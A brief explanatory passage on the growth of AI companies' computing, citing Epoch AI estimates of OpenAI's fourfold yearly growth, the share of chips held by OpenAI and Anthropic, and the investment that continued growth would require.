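AI developers have grown faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. At the same pace, a 20% share would reach about 80% within five years, and after that the two companies could grow only as fast as the total.

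Fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual doubling would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030 and $32 trillion in 2032, about as much as the United States now produces in a year. However willing investors were to spend, they could not sustain that for long unless AI greatly enlarged the economy, as it does in Davidson's model.

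Progress would continue if spending levelled off. With a constant budget, companies could buy about 30% more computing each year as chips improve, and the total stock would keep growing. But the amount they buy each year would take about nine years to grow tenfold, compared with twenty months if it quadrupled every year.
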